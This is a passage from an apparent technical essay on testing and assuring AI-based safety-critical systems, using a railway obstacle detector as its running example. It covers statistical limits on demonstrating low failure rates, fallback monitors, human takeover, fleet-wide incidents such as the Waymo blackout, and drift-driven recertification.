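The formula assumes that trials are independent, and independent trials are easy to overcount. A camera that takes ten pictures a second produces 2,995 in about five minutes. If they all show one dummy on one stretch of track, the railway has evidence about a single encounter. Salako and Muhammad count each decision by the system as a trial, rather than each camera reading, and still describe independence as approximate at best. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, relax the assumption by adding a second unknown, the probability that a failure is immediately followed by another.

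The trials must also be representative within each condition. A railway that always tested with a large, bright dummy would learn little about how well its system detects dark branches, even if it rained exactly as often in the trials as in service. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) warns that learned algorithms tend to do worse on less common cases, and recommends measuring error rates within each scenario. It also points out that an estimate of how well a system recognises unfamiliar objects assumes that those in the test resemble the ones it will meet later, which no list of scenarios can ensure and nobody can check before deployment.

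Finally, the detector must stay the same, but the main purpose of stress testing is to find failures and fix them, and each fix produces a different detector. Littlewood and Strigini note that a bad fix can increase unreliability without limit, and that only a long run without failures can restore confidence. This is a greater worry for a learned detector, because the retrained copies in D'Amour and colleagues' study behaved very differently from one another under stress. A railway that uses its 149 rain trials to improve the detector therefore needs 149 new ones to support a claim about the improved version.

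### The limit for very low failure rates

Testers can run a few thousand trials on a test track, but many safety requirements are far stricter than one failure in 1,000. For critical equipment in airliners, a common requirement is fewer than one catastrophic failure in 10⁹ hours. Littlewood and Strigini do not think this is excessive, because it still leaves a chance of about 10% that such a failure occurs in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

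In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a ten-hour flight. A system that just meets this requirement fails on average once in about 10¹⁰ hours. Testers running one copy would wait about 1.1 million years for a failure. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give a very imprecise estimate of the failure rate.

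Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result in a different way. They considered an observer who starts with no information about a program and sees it run for t₀ hours without failure. That observer should put the probability of a further t hours without failure at t₀ / (t₀ + t), so the chance of surviving another t₀ hours is one half. The observer must therefore see 10⁹ hours without failure to expect an even chance of another 10⁹. Debugging does not remove the need for such long observation, because the remaining faults usually cause failures only rarely. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced errors only about once in 5,000 years of running.

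Kalra and Paddock made the best-known calculation for cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), using the same formula as for the train. American drivers had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show at 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher, automated cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries and crashes are much more frequent, so a few million miles without an injury or a crash would be enough to show that those rates are no higher.

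The time needed depends on the size of the fleet. Ten thousand cars could cover 275 million miles in under seven weeks, but a company with that many cars on public roads has in effect already put them into service. Kalra and Paddock wanted to know what test driving could show before that point.

Railways face the same difficulty. In *Probabilistic Risk Assessment of an Obstacle Detection System*, Gleirscher, Haxthausen and Peleska (2023) use 10⁻⁷ per hour as the tolerable rate at which a driverless freight train's detector reports a clear track when an obstacle is present. Demonstrating this rate in ordinary running would take about 30 million hours without a miss, or about 3,400 years for one train.

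Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, argue that the reliability that testers can demonstrate depends on the system, the other evidence about it and how much testing they can do. A small shutdown system for a reactor, for example, differs enormously from an air traffic control network. They therefore reject the fixed limit, such as a failure probability of 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ per demand, that later writers have often attributed to them.

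### Faster tests and duplicate detectors

Much of the 30 million hours would be wasted, because a detector can miss an obstacle only when one is present. Suppose a train meets one obstacle in every 20,000 hours of running. A limit of 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour then allows the detector to miss 1 obstacle in 500. The railway could support a claim that the detector meets this limit with about 1,500 staged encounters, provided that they matched the mix of obstacles and conditions found in service and the detector missed no obstacles.

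Butler and Finelli accept that this kind of acceleration can work for systems that rarely have to act. In their example, each test takes a tenth of a second. If the system receives ten inputs a second in service, showing that it meets the 10⁻⁹ requirement takes over a million years of testing, but if it receives one a month, 16 days are enough. They consider 16 days optimistic, since slow systems usually need more time per input and somebody must also check each answer.

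Simulation makes it practical to run large numbers of trials. Looking back in 2011, Littlewood and Strigini agreed that faster computers had eased the statistical problem, but thought the main doubt had moved to the test equipment and the means of judging results. For example, a million simulated encounters in unrealistic rain would give a precise estimate of the failure rate in the simulation rather than the rate in service.

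Another response is to test parts of the system separately and calculate the reliability of the whole. Gleirscher and colleagues combine a learned detector with a conventional image-processing program, and the pair raises the alarm if either reports an obstacle. For a system with three such pairs and a further voting stage, they calculate a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for trains running at up to 120 km/h. The calculation requires the detectors to fail independently, which they propose to check with a statistical test.

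Littlewood and Strigini's objection is that some inputs are hard for everyone, so programs tend to fail together even if separate teams wrote them. The train shows how much this can matter. Suppose the railway adds a second detector with the same miss rates, and that within each kind of weather the two fail independently. Someone who knew only the overall rate might square it and expect both to miss 0.00195², or about 4 obstacles in a million. The correct calculation squares the rates for each kind of weather first:

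0.95 × 0.001² + 0.05 × 0.02² ≈ 0.000021

This is 21 in a million, more than five times as many, because rain makes both detectors more likely to fail at the same time. The second detector is still a large improvement, but its benefit would shrink further if the two shared other weaknesses in the rain, such as trouble with dark branches.

### Adding evidence from before the test

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Bayesian methods also let an assessor use what developers know about a vehicle before it reaches the road. The assessor judges how probable different failure rates are before the test (the prior), then updates those probabilities with the test results. When a test produces few or no failures, however, the estimate depends heavily on the prior, and people can rarely justify a complete prior.

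Conservative Bayesian inference asks for less. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, need only the failure rate that the designers aimed for, ε, the assessor's confidence that they achieved it, θ, and a floor below which the rate cannot fall. Many priors fit these facts, and the method uses the one least favourable to the system. For a test without failures, this prior puts probability θ on a rate of exactly ε and the rest on a rate barely worse than the claimed limit, p. After n successes, the confidence that the system meets the limit is at least

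θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ].

Zhao and colleagues applied this to Kalra and Paddock's problem. If an assessor is 90% confident beforehand that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, 69 million miles without a death are enough for 95% confidence that they are at least as safe as human drivers. If the assessor's prior confidence is 10%, it takes 476 million miles. Kalra and Paddock's figure of 275 million lies between the two.

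The same calculation works for the train. Suppose the engineers aimed for 1 miss in 10,000 in clear weather, an assessor is 90% confident they succeeded, and the railway wants to claim 1 in 1,000. The assessor starts with odds of 9 to 1 and needs 19 to 1. Each success multiplies the odds by (1 − ε)/(1 − p), or about 1.0009, so 830 successes in a row are enough, compared with 2,995 before. If the assessor were 10% confident at the start, the railway would need 5,710.

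The smaller number depends mostly on the prior, because 830 trials raise the assessor's confidence only from 90% to 95%. Zhao and colleagues suggest that high prior confidence could come from simple safety subsystems that engineers can verify by conventional means. A learned detector on its own offers much less evidence of this kind. No number of successes can support a claimed failure rate below 1 in 10,000, because the assessor has given no grounds for believing in a lower one.

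Zhao and colleagues also examined how much driving an updated version needs. Suppose the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that the new version is no worse, all those miles count and it needs no more. At 99% certainty, the new version needs about 19 million miles of its own. At 80%, it needs about 170 million, which is more than the 69 million that sufficed for the old version. The old version needed fewer because the assessor was 90% confident that it met its design goal, but knows only that the new one is probably no worse than the old.

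Poor records can make such methods less cautious than they look. Salako and Muhammad compare an assessor who knows only that a failure occurred with one who also knows whether it was a missed danger or a false alarm. Without failures, both reach the same conclusion. After one failure, the less-informed assessor can regain confidence through further successes. But under one set of prior beliefs, the better-informed assessor's guaranteed confidence falls to zero and further successes cannot restore it. More specific prior beliefs about each type of failure remove this extreme result. The railway should at least log misses and false alarms separately and state its prior beliefs about each.

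### One estimate for each situation

The methods so far either produce one failure rate for the whole system or require the tester to set up a separate calculation for each condition. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) describes a way to update many such calculations with data from tests and service. The method divides the operating conditions into situations, such as a rainy night, and counts successes and failures in each. It then weights the estimates by how often each situation occurs, much as in the train calculation, but also keeps a measure of how little evidence supports each estimate.

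Their main example is a program that detects people in pictures from vehicles.

| Situation | People detected | People missed | Estimated detection rate | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All together | 16,101 | 8,549 | 65.3% | 0.0001 |
| Clear day | 2,758 | 1,484 | 65.0% | 0.0005 |
| Rainy night | 218 | 157 | 58.1% | 0.005 |
| Fog at dawn or dusk | 5 | 17 | 25.0% | 0.083 |

Each estimate starts from one imaginary success and one imaginary failure, which are added to the real counts. In fog at dawn or dusk, 5 of 22 people were detected, so the estimated detection rate is (5 + 1)/(22 + 2), or 25%. The uncertainty is the share of the evidence that is imaginary, 2/24. The pooled figure hides the poor result in fog and the small sample of 22 people behind it. When Herd and colleagues combined the situations properly, the overall detection rate stayed at 65.3%, but the uncertainty was 21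 times as large as in the pooled calculation. These rates do not measure how often a vehicle would fail to notice a pedestrian as it approached, because a distant, half-hidden person in one picture counts the same as a person in plain view nearby.

The starting point matters more when failures are rare. If the train's detector missed nothing in 500 clear trials, the same rule would give an estimated miss rate of 1 in 502, about twice the true figure. This estimate is cautious, but it also shows that the railway can learn little about a good detector from a few hundred trials, however it analyses the results.

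Herd and colleagues acknowledge other weaknesses. Old evidence counts as much as new, so the estimate can lag behind a change. If the system mistakes a foggy scene for a clear one, or the reverse, it assigns the evidence to the wrong situation. Dividing the conditions finely also requires many trials. With the 1,024 combinations counted earlier, the railway would need over 150,000 trials without a miss to support a miss rate of even 1 in 50 in each. In practice it would have to merge combinations or assume that similar ones have similar miss rates, an assumption that does not always hold for a learned algorithm.

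### How far premise 2 holds

For failure rates like those in the example, the premise is sound if the railway has several thousand separate encounters, a record of the conditions in which obstacles appear, and a detector unchanged since the test. Littlewood and Strigini are right to dismiss stress testing as a measurement when the results are raw scores or the output of automated searches, but they are too harsh on tests in which the railway chose the conditions with known probabilities and reweighted the results.

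Tests alone seldom suffice to support a claimed failure rate of 10⁻⁷ per hour or lower. Unless dangerous situations are rare and easy to stage, most of the confidence has to come from the design, earlier experience or an assumption that separate channels fail independently. Conservative Bayesian inference is useful here mainly because it requires the assessor to write down how much of the claim depends on these sources.

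Even at modest rates, the estimate covers only the conditions on the railway's list. Suppose that 1% of encounters happen with wet snow on the lens, a condition nobody thought to test, and that the detector then misses half of the obstacles. The miss rate in service would be about 0.69%, three and a half times the estimate, even though every calculation in the railway's report was correct for the conditions it had tested.

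## Keeping the function going when the algorithm fails

Even if the railway has estimated its detector's miss rate correctly, the detector will still miss some obstacles, and it may miss many in conditions that nobody tested, such as wet snow on the lens. The other half of the claim about stress testing concerns functional continuity, which means that a system keeps performing its function at an acceptable level, perhaps a reduced one, when parts of it fail. The train's function is to carry passengers along the line without hitting anything. The railway has to decide beforehand what reduced level it would accept, such as half speed during a storm.

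### Stopping, carrying on or slowing down

A fail-safe system responds to a failure by entering a state where it can do little harm, which for a train usually means standing still. A fail-operational system keeps working in full, normally because it has a spare for whatever has failed. Graceful degradation is between the two: the system keeps working at a reduced level. An airliner's critical controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft cannot stop in mid-air, whereas a railway can choose whether to stop its trains or keep them running.

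A second camera can take over when the first fails, but heavy rain impairs both at once, as with the duplicate detectors. To keep operating fully through a storm, the railway would need a sensor with different weaknesses, such as radar.

Stopping is cheaper, but a train that stopped at every doubt would be useless as transport. Stopping can also be dangerous, for instance if passengers climb out onto the track. *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (2023) notes that a drone landing at the first sign of trouble can likewise create new hazards. Its control method therefore checks that the fallback is safe in the current situation instead of assuming that a "catch-all" fallback exists.

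### From the first sign of trouble to normal service

In graceful degradation, a monitor detects trouble, a switch transfers control to a fallback, the function runs at a reduced level, and normal service resumes. Each of these four steps can fail separately, so each needs its own measure.

| Step | Measure | What the railway would record |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor detects trouble | Detection rate and false interventions | Share of heavy-rain encounters, and of clear ones, in which the monitor triggers |
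| The switch hands over control | Time to switch | Seconds from the onset of heavy rain until the train reaches the lower speed |
| The fallback runs the function | Level of service kept | Speed and punctuality, along with the miss rate at the lower speed |
| Normal service returns | Time to recover | Minutes from the end of the rain until the train is back at full speed |

Slowing down helps because the railway counts an alarm as a miss if it comes too late for the train to stop. A train braking at a steady 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 480 metres to stop from 100 km/h but only about 120 metres from 50 km/h, because stopping distance grows with the square of speed. If rain cuts the detector's range for a fallen branch to 200 metres, the alarm comes too late at 100 km/h but in time at 50 km/h.

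The train takes about 17 seconds and 360 metres to slow from 100 to 50 km/h. If the monitor needs ten seconds of pictures before it triggers, the train covers another 280 metres at 100 km/h before braking. The railway should therefore time the switch from the onset of the rain, so that the measurement includes those ten seconds.

The railway also needs a rule for returning to normal service. Without one, the train would keep braking and accelerating when rain hovers around the monitor's threshold. The railway could require ten dry minutes before the train speeds up again, though recovery would then take longer.

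### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A rain gauge on the roof would be a good monitor for heavy rain. It is independent of the camera and the learned algorithm, so it would still work when rain makes the detector fail. But it detects only a problem that somebody anticipated, and it would not react to snow left on the lens after a snowfall had ended.

A more general approach is to look for inputs unlike those in the training data, which researchers call out-of-distribution detection. A typical method scores how much each picture differs from the training pictures and flags it when the score passes a threshold. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, review such methods and use a traffic-sign reader for European cars to explain why failures can occur. The reader may encounter a Chinese sign, which is outside its operational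 design domain, or a rare European sign, which is inside the domain but may appear too seldom in the training pictures. It may also have failed to learn a particular sign because of how the developers set up the training.

A score that measures distance from the training pictures should pick up the Chinese sign and may pick up the rare one. It is much less likely to pick up a sign that appears in the training pictures but that the reader never learned. The railway could have the same problem with rain. If the training pictures included plenty of heavy rain and the detector still missed 1 obstacle in 50, rainy pictures would be close to the training pictures and the monitor might never trigger. The monitor could also trigger on a freshly painted platform, which is unfamiliar but harmless. Testers should therefore check whether the monitor triggers when the detector is likely to miss something,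 as well as whether it recognises unfamiliar pictures.

### What the monitor gains and what it costs

Suppose that the railway's monitor recognises 90% of encounters in heavy rain and slows the train until the detector misses only 1 obstacle in 1,000. In the other 10% the train runs at full speed and the detector still misses 1 in 50. The overall miss rate is then

0.95 × 0.001 + 0.05 × (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.02) = 0.001095,

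or about 0.11%, compared with 0.195% without the monitor. If the monitor also triggers in 2% of clear-weather encounters, the share of encounters in which the train runs slowly is

0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.02 = 0.064,

or 6.4%. The table compares this policy with three others. It assumes that a stopped train hits nothing and that running slowly does not reduce misses in clear weather.

| Policy | Misses per 100,000 encounters | Encounters with the train slowed or stopped |
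|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 195 | None |
| The monitor slows the train | 110 | 6.4% |
| The monitor stops the train | 103 | 6.4% |
| A more sensitive monitor, which triggers in 97% of rain and 10% of clear encounters, slows the train | 103 | 14.4% |

Stopping the train instead of slowing it would avoid about six more misses per 100,000 encounters, but would halt the train in 6,400 of those encounters. The more sensitive monitor avoids about seven more misses but more than doubles the slow running. Even a perfect rain monitor would leave 100 misses, 95 of them in clear weather, so once the monitor works reasonably well, the railway would gain more from improving the detector in clear weather than from improving the monitor further.

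False interventions also look worse to control-centre staff than they do in the table, because the table counts encounters rather than running time. If heavy rain takes up only 2% of running time and the monitor triggers at the same rates, the train runs slowly for about 3.8% of the time, more than half of it in clear weather. Staff who see that most slowdowns are unnecessary may start to override the monitor, much as the paper-mill operators rejected their controllers.

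The calculation also assumes the monitor is no more likely to fail in the encounters that are hardest for the detector. This assumption is doubtful if both use the same camera. Suppose the 10% of rain encounters that the monitor fails to recognise account for half of the detector's misses in rain. The overall miss rate would then be about 0.15%, and the monitor would provide little more than half the expected benefit.

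Testing the fallback takes more work than testing the monitor. With 500 encounters in heavy rain, the railway could measure a 90% detection rate for the monitor to within about three percentage points. To support the claim that a slow train misses no more than 1 obstacle in 1,000 in heavy rain, it would need 2,995 encounters without a miss, all in those conditions and at the lower speed. The railway could reasonably accept a limit of 1 in 300, which needs only about 900 such encounters, because the overall miss rate would still be only 0.12% if the true rate were that high.

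### When many vehicles need help at once

The calculation treats each encounter separately, but a storm affects every train on the line. Driverless taxis in San Francisco had a similar problem on 20 December 2025, when a power failure hit nearly a third of the city and knocked out many traffic lights. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes sends a remote assistant a confirmation request and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the confirmation procedure had worked in smaller outages.

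Waymo (2026) gave California's regulator a fuller account. The cars had no notable trouble for the first few hours. At about 5 pm, the requests rose well above their usual volume, answers slowed, and some cars waited at intersections. The company suspended its service at about 5:55 pm. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area, and they made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. Some of these stops were unrelated to dark signals, and more than 96% ended with the car driving on by itself.

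A test of a single car would probably not have revealed the problem, because a single request usually gets a prompt answer. A hypothetical team that can answer 20 requests a minute can keep up with 15, but when 30 come in, ten more cars are left waiting every minute. Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that he saw an "operational management failure" and no apparent fault in the cars' software. The stalled cars also got in each other's way. A commentary from Stanford CIS, the university's internet law centre, suggests that a company that treats each vehicle as independent may have difficulty clearing such a jam.

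The cars' caution did not always keep other people safe. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), written with the city's emergency services, describes an ambulance that arrived 40 minutes late after a disabled Waymo car blocked its way. Emergency dispatchers called the company's hotline 31 times, and one staff member spent 53 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. Recovery was also slow, as reports peaked between 6 and 8 pm, after Waymo had suspended its service. The agency admits that its records are incomplete and that the cars' effects are hard to separate from those of the blackout.

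Waymo has since set up alerts for a sudden rise in such requests, and it can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer of them. This reduces the remote assistants' workload, but it also removes some human checks, so safety depends more on how well the cars handle dark traffic signals alone. Fixing one overload also does not prevent a different one. A car can wait safely only while its battery lasts, and *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (Trock, 2026) reports that idling cars ran out of charge in holiday gridlock and blocked traffic for hours.

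If one control centre looked after 40 trains and each train's monitor alerted a controller when it rained, the railway would need to test what happens when all 40 alerts arrive within a few minutes. SFMTA wants regulators to require something similar of taxi companies. The companies would have to expand their emergency plans as their fleets grow, and test those plans in tabletop exercises and, on request, in trials on the road.

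### A person as the fallback

Having enough controllers does not solve the problem if they are no better than the algorithm when it fails. *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (Morey, Rayo and Woods, 2025) describes an experiment on this question, also published in *npj Digital Medicine*. Their method, Joint Activity Testing, measures people and AI together, and looks separately at cases in which the AI does well, moderately and badly.

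The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive-care cases and rated their concern about each patient. They worked under four conditions: with no AI help, with a predicted percentage chance of an emergency, with annotations that highlighted relevant data, and with both. Participants did well if they gave high ratings to patients who were heading for an emergency and low ratings to the others.

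Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. A fall of more than 100% suggests a score that can drop below zero, which fits the researchers' statement that participants consistently mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and the reverse. Nurses without AI handled some of these cases easily. Participants could see the patient's data in every condition, but according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), the prediction, shown as a solid red bar, overwhelmed any effect of the annotations.

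Most of the participants were students rating old cases on a screen, so the percentages probably do not apply to railway controllers. But the experiment shows why it is a mistake to test the person and the algorithm separately and multiply their miss rates. Suppose the detector misses 1 obstacle in 50 in heavy rain, and a controller watching the same video without aid misses 1 in 10. If their misses were independent, the pair would miss 1 in 500. But if a "track clear" message makes the controller overlook half the obstacles that the detector has missed, the pair will miss 1 in 100.

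Teng, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of AI misinformation on diagnostic accuracy and confidence calibration*, found a similar imbalance in a randomised trial with 111 medical students. Misleading AI explanations made the students' diagnoses less accurate, while correct ones did not significantly improve them compared with no explanation.

### An aid that disappears and an aid that is wrong

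People cope better with some failures than with others. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (2015), Wickens, Clegg and colleagues had participants diagnose faults in a simulated process-control plant. Some had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning disappeared for one group and gave wrong advice to another. A control group never had an aid.

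Both failures made participants slower and less accurate and increased their workload. Accuracy fell much more when the aid was wrong than when it disappeared. The researchers attribute this to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's advice without checking the evidence for it. When the aid disappeared, participants took longer but lost only a modest amount of accuracy. The researchers attribute this to complacency, since participants had been monitoring less closely because the aid had been reliable.

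A monitor is also useful when the fallback is a person, because a missing aid is easier to deal with than a wrong one. A detector that reports a clear track from a frozen picture is a wrong aid. If the monitor detects the freeze and blanks the display, the controller has a missing aid instead. Wickens and colleagues similarly recommend that an aid indicate when its confidence is low.

The controller still has to respond when the algorithm fails. In *Under pressure*, an experiment with a simulated automated car, six drivers took control after a silent failure and nine after an announced one. The difference was not statistically significant. The silent failure was only a loss of the turn signals, so the result is weak evidence about emergencies, but it is a reason to measure how often people take over rather than assume that a warning is enough.

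How well people take over also depends on how much the automation normally does. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants steered a simulated robot arm by hand, with a guidance line on the screen, or with an autopilot that followed the line. After six trials without a fault, the line led into a table. The autopilot had helped most while the line was right and did the most harm when it was wrong, whereas the line alone helped somewhat and did little harm. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* (Griffiths, Bowden and colleagues, 2025) also reports that, in a simulated air traffic control task, participants with less automation were faster to resolve conflicts that the automation had missed. A controller who regularly does part of the watching may therefore be a better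 fallback than one who only answers alarms, though the railway would save less on staff.

Researchers disagree about whether it helps to show people what the automation is doing. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens counts 15 studies of such transparency. Twelve found that it reduced the harm from automation failures, and none found that it increased the harm. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, participants followed wrong recommendations about which way to manoeuvre 60.6% of the time with a transparent aid and 51.3% without one, which was not a significant difference. The annotations in the nursing experiment did not help much either.

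The type of information may explain part of the disagreement. In one of the successful experiments that Wickens describes, people with air traffic control experience received a side view of the aircraft's altitudes, which their normal display did not provide. They could use it to check the aid's advice. The nursing participants already had the data they needed. If this is right, a radar picture would help the railway's controllers more than an explanation of the detector's reasoning.

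### What a continuity test has to include

According to Premise 3, knowing the failures lets designers prepare fallbacks and check that they work. The rain tests show the railway where it needs a fallback but not whether the fallback works, because testing the detector alone leaves out the monitor, the handover and the slow running. Suppose the monitor recognises 90% of rain encounters, but its command reaches the brakes only 80% of the time. The train then slows in 72% of rain encounters and the overall miss rate is about 0.13%, but the detector's test results would be the same as before.

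Liu and Liu (2026), in *Recoverability-Centered Trajectory Governance for Long-Horizon Clinical AI Agents*, propose stricter tests for AI agents that manage patients' care over long periods. The tests should explicitly cover failures of the agent, of the service that supervises it, and of the communication route or shared infrastructure. Testers should check separately that the supervising service detects the danger, that it actually restricts the agent, and that the alert reaches a person responsible for acting on it. A takeover counts only if that person confirms the state of the case and accepts responsibility, because someone can acknowledge an alert without acting on it. The proposal still needs trials in practice, but most of it would also suit a railway.

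The railway can use fault injection to test its fallback. It could disable the rain gauge during a storm, cut the radio link while a controller is taking over, or trigger the monitors on all 40 trains at once. It should continue each test until the trains are back at full speed, because a fallback that works may still be unacceptable if normal service takes a day to resume.

Tests with people are slower and more expensive than tests of equipment. Correa-Jullian, Han and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Trust in Automation on Safety Outcomes*, put drivers in a simulator where the automated car began to follow the vehicle ahead too closely, sometimes with a warning and sometimes without. Each of the 72 volunteers faced four scenarios in a session of about 90 minutes, but the researchers could use data from only 50 volunteers. A railway with a few dozen controllers cannot expect to measure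 rare human errors precisely, but a handful of exercises may be enough to expose a hotline that nobody answers or a display that controllers misread.

Tests of this kind make premise 3 reasonable for the disruptions that the railway has rehearsed, at the scale it rehearsed. Waymo's procedure had coped with smaller outages, but that did not show how it would perform in a larger one. The railway should therefore increase the number of trains in its exercises until the control centre can no longer keep up, and limit the service in bad weather to fewer trains than that. Fallbacks also stand idle most of the time, so even if the detector has not changed, a seized valve or an out-of-date telephone number can go unnoticed until the railway needs the fallback.

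## When a test result goes out of date, and how often to repeat it

A test result can go out of date even if the detector hasn't changed. If the climate on the line changes so that heavy rain accounts for 10% of encounters instead of 5%, the overall miss rate rises from 0.195% to 0.29%. The detector performs as before in each kind of weather, so both track results remain correct, but the weights used to combine them into an estimate for service are now wrong.

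With the fallback, a monitor that slows the train in rain, the miss rate rises only from 0.11% to 0.12%. But the train now runs slowly in 10.8% of encounters instead of 6.4%, so passengers would notice the delays long before anyone noticed the extra misses.

According to premise 4, repeating the tests catches changes in the system or its surroundings. Repeating the track trials would not reveal this change, because the two miss rates would be the same as before. To catch it, the railway would also have to repeat its count of how often obstacles appear in the rain.

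### What ends a result's validity

A test result describes one version of a model, used for a particular purpose in a particular environment. If any of these changes, the result may become unreliable.

Retraining is the most obvious change to the model. Even retraining on the same pictures can alter performance under stress, as D'Amour and colleagues found with their 50 copies. Engineers can also change the model's behaviour without retraining it, for example by moving the threshold at which the detector raises the alarm.

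Learned components are especially sensitive to their surroundings because outside data partly replace a written specification. Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018) warn in a report for NASA, *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, that a change in the outside world may make such components behave in unintended ways.

A new use can invalidate a result even if the model and the weather stay the same. If the railway raises its speed limit from 100 to 120 km/h, a train braking at 0.8 metres per second squared needs about 690 metres to stop instead of 480. An alarm at 550 metres, which used to count as a success, now counts as a miss. The railway can work out the new miss rate from its old trials if it recorded the distance of each alarm, but it will have to repeat the trials if it recorded only passes and failures.

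### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a change over time that makes past test results a worse guide. Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models*, present the consensus of an expert group hosted by the UK medicines regulator. They compare two blocks of data collected at different times and distinguish three cases, where X is the model's input and y is the right answer.

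- In covariate drift, the distribution of inputs, P(X), changes. The rise in heavy rain is an example.
- In target drift, the distribution of right answers, P(y), changes. If a fence beside the line collapses and cattle stray onto the track, more pictures will contain an obstacle.
- In concept drift, the relation between inputs and right answers, P(y | X), changes. If the railway decides that a branch lying just outside the rails now counts as an obstacle, the right answer changes for a picture that is otherwise the same.

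One event can cause several kinds at once. A stormier climate brings more rainy pictures and also more fallen trees.

Covariate drift can be abrupt. Rotalinti and colleagues describe a study of an AI system that looked for breast cancer in X-ray images. A software update to the X-ray equipment altered the brightness values in the images, and the system then recalled three times as many women for further tests, although the AI model had not changed. An update to the train's camera could affect the detector in a similar way. Unlike the change in rainfall, it could alter the miss rate within each kind of weather, so reweighting the old results would not be enough.

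The classification of drift does not always follow the formulas. Rotalinti and colleagues count a manufacturer's decision to move an alarm threshold as concept drift, even though the right answer for each input stays the same. For planning tests, it is simpler to treat a new threshold as a new version of the model.

The three kinds need different evidence. The railway can detect covariate drift by comparing old inputs with new ones, without knowing whether the detector was right. To detect concept drift, it needs correct answers to compare with the detector's outputs. Any of the three can reduce performance, so a fall in performance does not reveal its cause. Rotalinti and colleagues suggest first checking whether performance has fallen, then looking for changes in the inputs and how they are measured, and finally reviewing the labels. Even then, determining how much each cause contributed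 remains an open problem.

### Watching the conditions instead of the misses

Misses in service would be too rare for the railway to detect drift by counting them. Suppose it runs 40 trains for 5,000 hours a year each, and a train meets an obstacle once in 20,000 hours. The fleet then has ten encounters a year. At a miss rate of 0.195% it would have a miss about once in 51 years, and at 0.29% about once in 34 years. Nobody could tell these rates apart within the life of the trains. Rotalinti and colleagues list this difficulty among their unsolved problems, as reliable methods for detecting drift have to work with few labels or with outcomes that arrive late.

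Rainfall is much easier to measure. In this example the overall miss rate starts at 0.1% and rises by 0.019 percentage points for each percentage point of encounters that happen in heavy rain. If the railway will tolerate a miss rate of at most 0.25%, heavy rain can account for at most about 7.9% of encounters. Ten encounters a year are too few to measure that share directly either, but the railway can estimate it from weather records and a larger record of fallen trees and other obstructions. One wet year would not establish a trend, so the railway should compare that year with the weather station's records for earlier decades.

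General measures of drift can be misleading. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which Rotalinti and colleagues mention, measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving 5% of encounters from clear weather to heavy rain produces a gap of only 0.05 but increases misses by almost half. A change in the colour of the station platforms might produce a much larger gap in the pictures and no extra misses. The railway should weight each change by its effect on the miss rate instead of raising an alarm whenever the pictures look different.

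How quickly the railway must act depends on both the speed and the size of the drift. Rotalinti and colleagues give examples of gradual drift over 5 to 10 years and abrupt drift over days or weeks. They propose a warning threshold that leads to closer monitoring and an action threshold that leads to intervention. A sudden, large change might justify suspending the system at once, while a slow, small one could wait for routine maintenance. Unexpected improvements are also worth investigating, because a detector that suddenly reports half as many false alarms may also have begun to ignore real obstacles.

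### The case against a fixed expiry date

Many certificates are valid for a set number of years. Brecker, Lins and colleagues (2025), in *AI Impermanence*, argue that this is unsuitable for AI. In late 2022 they interviewed 26 experts: 14 who worked on AI systems in industry, eight researchers and four assessors. From the interviews, they distinguished accidental changes, changes that come with updates, and changes that are designed in because a system keeps learning in service.

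Certificates under the EU's data protection law can last three years, with yearly checks, if the certified system does not change substantially. The experts had often seen assessments become invalid for other reasons, such as changes in the weather or light, or wear in production machinery. Brecker and colleagues also cite the grocery delivery company Instacart, whose algorithm for suggesting replacements for missing products fell from 93% to 61% accuracy in March 2020, when the pandemic changed how people shopped. They recommend setting the validity period separately for each system, based on how its inputs and surroundings are changing.

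Their findings are also a reason to keep a maximum period. The experts said that assessors often cannot foresee which outside changes will matter, and that rare cases may first appear long after an assessment. If nobody knows what to watch for, a fixed date at least guarantees another assessment. A certificate could therefore expire after a year at the latest, or earlier if the railway detects a relevant change.

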